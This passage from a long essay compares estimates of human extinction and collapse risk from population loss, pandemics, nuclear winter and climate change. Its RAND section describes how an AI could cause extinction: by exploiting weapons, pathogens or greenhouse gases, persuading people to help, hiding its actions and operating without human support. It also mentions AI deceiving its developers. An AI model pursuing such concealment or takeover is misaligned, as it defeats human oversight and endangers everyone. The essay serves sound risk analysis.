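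Extinction is not certain below any of these numbers. Harmful inherited conditions become more common in a very small population, but the population may still grow. Rodriguez gives the example of today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, yet their numbers grew rapidly. But those 350 people lived among larger populations with working farms and markets, so the example is better evidence about the genetic effects of a small population than about whether one could survive a catastrophe.

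Survivors also have to be able to find one another to form a minimum viable population. Rodriguez imagines 800,000 survivors spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten. Each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to reach another. She expects roads, water sources and abandoned cities to draw people together, and thinks survivors could signal with fires or radios. In bands of the same size, 5,000 survivors would form 500 bands, each alone in an area about the size of Italy. The tournament's threshold therefore covers very different situations, since 5,000 people in one fertile valley have a much better chance than 5,000 scattered across the globe.

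A group of survivors that is too small or too scattered to recover may still take generations to die out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish completed extinction from an earlier stage at which people are still alive but can no longer reproduce enough to maintain their numbers. Drought, disease or a run of bad luck could kill the remaining people long after the original hazard had passed.

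Whether the remnant survives can then depend on how quickly it grows. Suppose an isolated community of 1,000 people has a 1% chance of dying out each year until it reaches 10,000, after which it is safe. If it grows by 3% a year, it needs about 78 years and has a 46% chance of getting there. If it grows by 1% a year, it needs about 231 years and has a 10% chance. With ten such communities facing independent risks, the chance that at least one reaches safety is 99.8% at the faster rate and 64% at the slower one.

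A ranking based on the chance of extinction by a fixed date can also miss slow extinctions. If a war in 2090 left 50,000 people alive and the last of their descendants died in 2200, a forecast of extinction by 2100 would not count the war, even though it led to extinction.

### Rodriguez's three scenarios

Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power and government, producing little or nothing for more than six months. She considered three disasters that might cause it.

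| Disaster | People left | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% die, with no major damage to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% die, with major damage and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% die in a nuclear and biological war, with major damage and a changed climate | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that the first disaster would cause a worldwide collapse. After the second, she expects famine and fighting to kill hundreds of millions more, leaving between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people alive. After the third, natural shocks might reduce the population to tens of thousands. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. If she is right, collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction unless the original disaster itself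 kills almost everyone.

Rodriguez also worked out how pessimistic someone would have to be to disagree. Suppose the 800,000 survivors of the third disaster form 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The probability that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If they instead form 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance, the probability is 45%. She thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure for groups of that size, which lowers the probability of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

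These calculations assume that the groups live or die independently, and Rodriguez warns that they understate the risk if this is wrong. A nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and all the survivors might share the same shock and distrust of strangers. She thinks the assumption is fairly reasonable because survivors would be spread out and unable to travel far. But her calculations include nothing like the 2% common cause in the example above, so they can't be used to rule out a hazard that reaches everyone.

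Readers of her post disagreed with her in both directions. One thought she was too pessimistic about the first scenario, because if half of humanity died, half as many people would need food, and the survivors could keep the best half of the farmland and power stations running. Another replied that workers would stay at home during such a deadly pandemic. If fear of infection also stopped people cooperating in groups of more than about 100, most survivors might have to live by hunting and gathering, and they could wipe out the plants and animals they depended on.

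Fighting among the survivors is a more serious problem for her conclusion. Rodriguez argues that violence would subside once everyone had enough food, and that people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use weapons of mass destruction. A commenter pointed out that people also fight for power or revenge, and these survivors would have lost billions of relatives and neighbours. Some groups might be able to use such weapons again before anyone had restored treaties, stable governments or a balance of power. A partial collapse could then be more dangerous than a total one, because more weapons would still work. Another commenter suggested that groups might attack because they feared being attacked first, even if nobody wanted a war.

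The reader who found Rodriguez too pessimistic about the first scenario was more worried about future weapons. This reader thinks most of the extinction risk from war comes from a conflict with vastly larger nuclear arsenals, many kinds of biological weapon and drones that hunt down survivors. Such a war would affect a wide area and include a deliberate search for survivors, so Rodriguez's reassurance about collapse would not apply.

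Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step. She spent three hours or less on most of the topics, and left out a second catastrophe and extinction after centuries of stagnation. Her case is strongest against the idea that the end of industrial civilisation would by itself soon lead to extinction, and much weaker as an estimate of everything that might happen to a small population over the following centuries.

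### RAND's study of extinction by AI

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the US research organisation RAND, looked for ways round these protections. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They considered whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse or a global catastrophe as extinction.

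The team examined how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not target everyone, the fallout could not cover all the farmland, and there would be less soot than after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

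The team considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger. The team also found that ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, and that only a deliberate, large-scale release of much stronger and longer-lasting greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

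Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could come about by accident. According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human support

The AI would need to keep operating after society began to collapse, because it would have to take further action against the survivors. The team concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four requirements would fail, but they thought it plausible that someone could build one that did, perhaps unintentionally.

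One reply to *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argued that people would probably never regain control once AI had taken it, so the AI could take as long as it needed to kill them. Distance and food stores would then protect survivors less, since both work mainly by helping people outlast a temporary danger. But the argument assumes that the AI has already defeated humanity and wants the survivors dead, and such an AI might have other aims.

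RAND's findings show that mass death alone is poor evidence of extinction risk, even when a capable agent causes it. The team did not try to estimate how likely any scenario was, so the findings provide no extinction ratio to compare with the superforecasters' 18%. The team considered only three kinds of hazard, and an AI more capable than people might find others.

### The objection to looking for one lethal hazard

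Cremer and Kemp distrust both calculations that take one hazard at a time and the search for a single hazard that could kill everyone. They argue that this search also favours speculative dangers over familiar ones.

The example of the 100 refuges supports the point about interactions between catastrophes. Suppose a war destroys 80 of the refuges and leaves the other 20 unharmed. The war alone poses no extinction risk. A pandemic that gives each of the 100 refuges an independent 5% chance of survival has a 0.6% chance of causing extinction. If the pandemic follows the war, only 20 refuges remain, and the chance of extinction rises to about 36%.

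The combination may also be less likely than either event alone. If the war has a 10% chance of happening and the pandemic a 5% chance, and neither affects the other, the chance of both is 0.5%. The combination then contributes about 0.18 percentage points to the risk of extinction, while a pandemic without a war contributes only about 0.03. Most of the risk comes from the combination, and preventing either event would remove that part. A ranking of separate hazards has no obvious place for the combined risk, and leaving it out makes war appear to add no risk of extinction.

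Even if catastrophes interact, we still need to explain how the last people would die. If neither war nor disease reaches certain islands, more disasters on the mainland will not kill the islanders. Rodriguez's third scenario combines nuclear and biological weapons with ruined infrastructure and a changed climate, and she still considers extinction fairly unlikely. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports that 1.5–2°C of warming would probably set off six of 16 "tipping elements", parts of the climate system where change can become self-perpetuating. Warming could therefore cause several shocks at once, but this does not show that they would leave nowhere habitable.

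The complaint about speculative hazards is also partly right. Physical evidence limits what anyone can claim about an asteroid or a nuclear winter, but a writer can give an imagined technology whatever reach and lethality they need to make their argument. Still, it makes sense to treat an intelligent agent differently, because it could respond to the measures that survivors take. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence for each step: the first failure, its spread, the failure of efforts to stop it, and the loss of any chance of survival or recovery. They also want analysts to look for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before judging the overall risk. By that standard, an AI system that deceives its developers is evidence for an early step, but only weak evidence about whether such a system could find and kill people on a remote island.

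## Engineered and natural pandemics

The tournament's superforecasters thought natural and engineered pandemics about equally likely to cause mass death, but engineered ones much more likely to cause extinction. Williams reports that their estimates were also close at a lower threshold, with a 3.63% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years and a 4% chance that an engineered one would. The biological-risk experts gave 8.14% and 10.25%, a much smaller gap than the one between their extinction estimates.

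### Why natural pandemics rarely threaten everyone

Natural pandemics rank high for mass death because they have caused it before. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, mention the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people, and the Black Death, which killed over a quarter of Europeans. Most teams in the tournament put the historical rate of pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity within five years at about 0.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 would be 20–24%. Most forecasters gave a much lower chance because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health.

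The same history gives little support for fears of extinction. Ord points out that the great plagues killed 25–50% of people in some regions without causing civilisation to collapse across a continent. The worst losses came when several European diseases reached Native American peoples who had no immunity to them. The Western Abenaki, for example, lost 98% of their population, but the same death rate worldwide today would leave about 160 million people alive. Some forecasters added that a repeat would need a new pathogen, because global travel has already spread the existing ones.

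There is often a trade-off between lethality and spread. A pathogen that kills people quickly gives them less time to infect others, so natural selection may favour milder strains. The trade-off is weaker for diseases that kill late, as untreated HIV does.

Isolated populations also limit a pandemic's ability to cause extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that chickenpox and some other infections reach over 95% of a population. Even if a disease with that reach killed everyone it infected, up to 5% of humanity, about 400 million people, could escape infection.

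The fossil record supports the same conclusion. The only mammal species known to have died out through disease is a rat on Christmas Island. Ord argues that if natural causes gave humanity more than a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, our species and others like it would probably not have lasted as long as they have. This argument is less secure for pandemics than for asteroids, because people now live closer together, travel further and have much better medicine than their ancestors did. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that the argument also applies better to extinction than to unrecovered collapse, since a species can survive the loss of its civilisation.

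### What deliberate design could change

According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to countermeasures and global reach each exist in some disease, but no known disease combines all four. Evolution is unlikely to combine them, but they think advances in biotechnology might allow someone to do so. Deliberate design could therefore weaken the trade-off between lethality and spread, at least at first. After release, the pathogen would evolve like any other and might become milder.

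Medicine could also give less protection against an engineered pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%. They assume it would reduce existential risk by only 1%, because an attacker would probably have planned for medical countermeasures.

Distance is harder to overcome, because an engineered disease that spreads only through people still has to reach the islands and remote valleys that protect humanity from other hazards. Someone would also have to want it to reach those places. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 recorded or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, but found no evidence that any state had tried to develop one that could threaten humanity's existence. Many of the tournament's forecasters doubted that such weapons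 had much strategic value, since nobody can confine a contagious disease to an enemy.

### The estimates and how their authors reached them

The table sets Ord's estimates beside those of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods. It converts their annual figures into risks per century.

| Source and method | Hazard | Endpoint | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, personal judgement | Engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | 2020–2120 | 1 in 30 (3.3%) |
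| Ord, personal judgement | Natural pandemics | Existential catastrophe | 2020–2120 | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2008 survey | Engineered pandemics | Extinction | By 2100 | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research accidents and misuse | Altered pathogens from laboratories | Extinction or permanent collapse | One century | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, power law | Terrorism | Extinction | One century | 0.014% |
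| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, power law | Biological warfare | Extinction | One century | 0.005% |

Ord's figures are his overall judgement after reviewing past pandemics, laboratory escapes, weapons programmes, the spread of biotechnology and weaknesses in regulation. He did not calculate them from a model. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 2% from the same Oxford conference poll in which AI ranked joint first for extinction.

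Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second method starts with a study of research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which estimated a 0.002–0.1% chance per year that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of such research. They also assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary" and very conservative.

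The power-law method extends the pattern of past attacks and wars to much larger ones. In data on chemical and biological terrorism, each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. If the pattern continued, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of this size would lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is about 0.00014%.

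Both steps are open to doubt. The pattern may not hold for attacks far larger than any in the data. Five billion deaths in 2017 would have left more than two billion people alive, and Rodriguez, who studied whether collapse leads to extinction, considered extinction very unlikely even with 800 million survivors. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the estimate would fall a hundredfold. Advances in biotechnology could raise the estimate, because data on past attacks do not reflect what future attackers will be able to do.

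### How much of the gap comes from the endpoint

The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 330 times higher, but it also includes unrecovered collapse and other permanent losses of potential, and it covers about 20 more years.

These differences cannot explain the whole gap between Ord and the superforecasters, who must also disagree about how likely a catastrophic engineered pandemic is. The superforecasters saw only a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe permanently destroyed humanity's potential, the risk would be 0.8%, or about 1% with another 20 years at the same rate, and Ord's estimate would still be more than three times as high. If one catastrophe in ten had that result, the risk by 2100 would be 0.08%, about 40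 times below his estimate.

For natural pandemics, the difference in endpoint could explain the whole gap between the superforecasters' estimate and Ord's. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.0018%, and Ord's figure for existential catastrophe is between five and six times higher. The two would match if just under 1% of the catastrophes the superforecasters expected from natural pandemics led to unrecovered collapse. Ord says most of the remaining existential risk from natural pandemics comes from permanent collapse.

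Nobody knows exactly why the superforecasters' extinction estimate was so low, because the organisers did not ask for written reasons on that question. On related questions, forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and how likely it was that someone would use one successfully.

The experts' answers are harder to reconcile with one another. Their medians add up to 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths each by 2050, compared with two for the superforecasters. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the experts' medians were zero, while the superforecasters' added up to about 0.19. Yet the experts estimated a far higher risk of extinction from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. The experts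 may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

### Do the high estimates rest on evidence?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord has not justified either figure. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) accepts many of the facts Ord cites about laboratory accidents and weapons programmes, but finds no argument that leads from them to 1 in 30. A US government report on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, modelled at most 80 million deaths. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, but according to an expert Thorstad quotes, it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might build a pathogen that threatens everyone in order to deter attacks. Thorstad replies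 that nuclear weapons already serve that purpose and are much easier to aim.

Thorstad also rejects the common claim, made by Ord and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought human extinction. Whatever the cult wanted, it failed to turn anthrax into a weapon, so its history is weak evidence that a group seeking extinction could succeed.

On natural pandemics, Thorstad argues that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, a commenter on his post, replied that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far more lethal. Byrnes also objected to using past weapons programmes and today's amateur biology to judge a risk that extends to 2100, because biology in 2085 may be much more powerful. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay, answered that vaccines and protective equipment would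 improve too.

Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate was also disputed. One commenter found that the evidence in an earlier part of his series consisted of two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four experts. Another pointed out that the tournament's biological-risk experts gave a 1% chance of extinction, only about three times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. But those experts are poor evidence of what the field thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader of Williams's post that they were probably more worried about extinction than people at an ordinary health security conference would be.

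Thorstad's criticism is a good reason not to treat 1 in 30 as a measurement, but it does not establish any particular lower figure. Historical data are of little use for estimating the risk from technologies that nobody has built yet.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, a hazard that distance might not protect people from. Many of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove, and a mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite versions to those used by all known life. Nobody has created one, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that few natural predators would keep them in check. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without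 compelling evidence that they would be safe.

Unlike a human virus, a bacterium that could live in soil, water and wildlife would not need people to carry it, and it might outlast any food store. If the scientists are right, mirror bacteria could kill people in every refuge and damage the crops and animals that survivors would need. The scientists inferred this from what is known about immunity and ecology, because no mirror organism exists to observe.

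The forum post *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* notes that the report accompanying the warning concerns mirror bacteria, not mirror viruses, which would be very unlikely to pose a threat, partly because they could not use ordinary cells. Researchers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses mirror bacteria as an example of an engineered catastrophic risk. The tournament ended two years before the warning, so its forecasts do not reflect the warning.

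### A trial of AI help for beginners

AI could make engineered pandemics more likely by enabling more people to cause them. Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited* that language models are speeding up the spread of biotechnology to less skilled people. Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and concluded that biological weapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people expect.

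Hong and colleagues tested part of the question in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Beginners attempted a series of virology laboratory tasks, either with help from AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, again possibly by chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

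The trial measured uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. Clear uplift would have been a reason to raise estimates of the probability of an engineered outbreak, but it would not have shown whether such an outbreak could kill everyone. The trial also tested only beginners, while a pathogen that threatened humanity would probably have to come from experts or a state.

### Where pandemics rank under each definition

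On the broad collapse-based definition, natural and engineered pandemics rank close together, if a death toll of 10% is a fair substitute for collapse. The superforecasters put both behind nuclear weapons and AI. On an extinction-only definition, natural pandemics rank at the bottom, well below engineered ones, although estimates for engineered pandemics range from far below nuclear weapons to second place behind AI. The narrow collapse-based definition raises the risk from both, and may raise it by a larger factor for natural pandemics because their extinction risk is so small.

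A potential-based definition probably adds little further risk for either engineered or natural pandemics. A pandemic might help a dictator take power, but it cannot by itself keep the survivors under that rule or make their values permanent. AI can do both without killing many people, so engineered pandemics may rank further behind AI under this definition even if their estimated probability rises.

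Different evidence would change different parts of these rankings. Trials with newer AI models and more experienced participants would help show how many people could start an engineered outbreak. Faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and routine genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens could lower the chance of mass death from both kinds of pandemic, and Ord welcomes all three. To change the extinction estimate, researchers would need to learn whether one pathogen can combine the worst traits and whether any disease can reach people who have isolated themselves. They cannot safely build such a pathogen to settle the first question, so they will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of how past epidemics spread and how other species died out.

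## Nuclear winter and climate change

Nuclear war and climate change move up a ranking more than most hazards when it counts collapse as well as extinction. A large nuclear war could starve billions of people, many of them in countries that no warhead hit, but about a billion people still survive in the standard famine model. Climate change seems even less likely to kill everyone directly. Its importance depends largely on whether it would make other disasters more likely.

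### From warheads to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies review that Congress requested, divides the path to a nuclear winter into steps. Heat from the explosions sets buildings on fire, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking them. Where enough fuel burns close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful rising column of hot air. The column carries up smoke containing black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight.

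The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines in many places and crops fail.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the weather it produced in models of crops and fisheries. They worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year, once stored food had run out. The five smaller amounts of soot represent wars between India and Pakistan. The largest represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with strikes on China as well.

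| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

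The last column is for a scenario in which international trade has stopped and people eat half of the crops normally fed to livestock. Each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. The figures are out of a population of 6.7 billion because the data come from 2010.

With 5 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fall by an average of 7% over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and average temperatures on cropland drop by as much as 14.8°C. Famine would kill about 4% of humanity in the smallest war and about 14% in the next smallest. Tripling the soot from the smallest war would therefore be enough to push a regional war past the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

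Other crop models also show losses in the smallest war. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* combines six of them and finds that 5 million tonnes of soot would cut maize production by 13%, wheat by 11%, rice by 3% and soybeans by 17% over five years. In Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, Xia notes that estimates of what happens after the harvest fails rely on many assumptions and simplifications about how the food system would respond.

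### Would the soot rise high enough?

Xia and colleagues started their simulations with soot already high in the atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) also modelled the earlier steps, including the fires. They worked at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, and simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton warheads.

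Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather could remove it. The cooling was slight, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9–13 km, the climate responded much as it had in earlier studies. The two sides therefore disagree far more about how the fires would behave than about how the climate would respond to the soot.

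Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine paper, and several colleagues objected to the fire model, which the Los Alamos team had based on a suburban part of Atlanta with relatively little to burn. They also thought the wind was too strong, the air unrealistically dry and the 40-minute simulation too short. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner, Koo and colleagues answered that they had now tested a range of fuel loads, that their winds were light enough for a firestorm, and that the soot most likely to rise high does so early. They conceded that their model had not produced a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They also agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

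Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which makes the smoke rise higher. According to *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, a dry plume would have to start at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air to reach the stratosphere, and simulated dry plumes fell well short. This supports Robock's objection, because a model with dry air leaves out heat that the smoke needs to get that high.

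The amount of fuel matters at least as much. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) reports fire simulations run at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. When 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on average global climate. When 16 grams burned, in 100 simultaneous fires like the large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere. It affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

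In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observes that university and civilian government scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He thinks institutional interests partly explain the split. The Livermore result complicates that explanation, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and found significant cooling when it assumed enough fuel.

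Researchers still know surprisingly little about how much fuel cities contain. Earlier studies assumed 11 tonnes per person in the developed world, according to *COMBUST*, by Uhl, Cook and colleagues, including Robock (2025). The paper maps the burnable material in buildings and vehicles across the 48 contiguous US states, in squares 250 metres wide. The map should improve estimates for American cities, but it does not cover cities in India, Pakistan or Russia.

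Wildfires provide some evidence that soot can rise in the way the famine models assume. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere and stayed there for many months. But these fires contributed at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot each, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table.

### What the National Academies left open

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The committee found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems, economies and people would respond.

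It also criticised the wars researchers had chosen to model. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. For future work, the committee proposed baseline wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, along with a single explosion. The largest has fewer than half of the 4,400 warheads in Xia's largest war. At the same soot per warhead, it would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than any of her regional wars.

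The committee's main recommendation was that separate research groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

Most of the newer work concerns the later steps. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still starts from 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment to grow staple crops in chambers that imitate a nuclear winter. Wheat, canola and potatoes produced usable harvests under the conditions expected in the tropics. Under temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The crop models behind current famine estimates do not account for this collapse.

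### Hundreds of millions or billions?

The uncertainties about fires multiply one another:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × soot per tonne of fuel × share that rises high enough

Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, and 2% of the fuel becomes soot. With 16 grams of fuel burned per square centimetre, the fires produce about 4.2 million tonnes of soot. If 80% of it reaches the stratosphere, that is about 3.3 million tonnes. With 1 gram per square centimetre, the fires produce only 0.26 million tonnes. They are also weaker, so perhaps only 5% of the soot, or 0.013 million tonnes, reaches the stratosphere. The areas and percentages are invented, but they show how a 16-fold difference in fuel could become a 256-fold difference in stratospheric soot.

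The death toll also depends on what people do with the remaining food. Xia and colleagues estimate that 2.5 billion people could starve if a war put 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They also find that the world could feed everyone after the same war if people ate all the crops grown for livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food evenly between countries. Decisions about trade and rationing after a regional war could therefore matter as much as how high the smoke rises.

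Sharing food could not prevent mass starvation in the largest war scenario. Even if people ate half of the livestock feed and wasted no food at home, the calories available worldwide would fall by 71%. That would be enough to give about two people in five 1,911 calories a day. Emergency foods that need little sunlight could reduce the shortfall, but Xia's team did not include them or any switch to hardier crops. The team also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which could worsen the famine.

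Even if very little soot reaches the stratosphere, the largest war would kill about 360 million people directly, and more would die as trade and medical care broke down. The toll would reach the billions only through some other cause, such as a prolonged failure of the world's food trade.

### Why the modellers rarely predict extinction

In the largest war that Xia models, direct and famine deaths total at most 5.7 billion out of 6.7 billion people, so about a billion survive. Some of them would be in Australia, where spring wheat does fairly well in the model because temperatures become more favourable. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, although both would probably receive large numbers of refugees. The cooling is worst in the first few years, and survivors who get through them have a good chance of seeing harvests improve.

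Luke Oman worked with Robock on an influential 2007 simulation of nuclear winter. In an interview published in 2012, he estimated that a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. This is one scientist's judgement rather than a result of the climate model, but it is consistent with Rodriguez's view that extinction would be very unlikely with 800 million survivors, and with the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons.

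These reasons for optimism about extinction are much weaker for collapse. The famine models estimate the calories available but leave out whether governments, power grids and factories would keep working. If most people in the Northern Hemisphere starved, it is hard to see how its industrial economies could continue. The broad collapse-based definition would count that outcome even if New Zealand kept its parliament and universities.

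### Climate change as a direct killer

Climate change kills people through heat, floods, drought, hunger and disease. To cause extinction by itself, it would have to make every region uninhabitable, including those that are now cold. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal areas and some high ground cool enough to live in. He also thinks human emissions are very unlikely to trigger a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming would cause further warming until the oceans boiled away.

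Most projections are far below that level. In November 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures this century under current policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carried out their climate pledges. The climate could respond more strongly than these central projections imply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2–5°C of long-term warming.

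In *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), the researcher John Halstead built several models to estimate the chance of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. Like Ord, he found no plausible way for warming to kill the last survivors. Neither argument helps much in judging whether warming could bring down a government, or several at once.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

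*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction from climate change "dangerously underexplored". It points out that warming has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely, but more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Damage may also grow faster than temperature, which would make the worst outcomes even worse.

"Climate Endgame" (Kemp et al., 2022) gives four reasons for concern about catastrophic climate change. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of some past societies and in all five major mass extinctions of the past half-billion years. It could help trigger other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. It could also strain food, water and economies enough that they fail together. And it could leave people less able to recover from an unrelated catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

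Kemp and colleagues propose a research agenda in four parts. Climate scientists would study long-term extreme states of the Earth, including the tipping points that might lead to them. The Leibniz Association's *Considering catastrophe* mentions methane from thawing permafrost, the loss of forests that absorb carbon, and vanishing cloud cover. Other researchers would examine how warming could cause mass death and illness, and what makes societies fragile. The last part would combine these studies and consider climate change alongside other threats. Kemp and colleagues argue for doing this research but do not estimate the probability of collapse or extinction, so their paper cannot by itself determine where climate change ranks.

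Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie criticised the paper in the same journal later that year. They argued that climate research already focuses heavily on extreme outcomes, often using scenarios with implausibly high emissions, and that overstating the danger also does harm. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic climate risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

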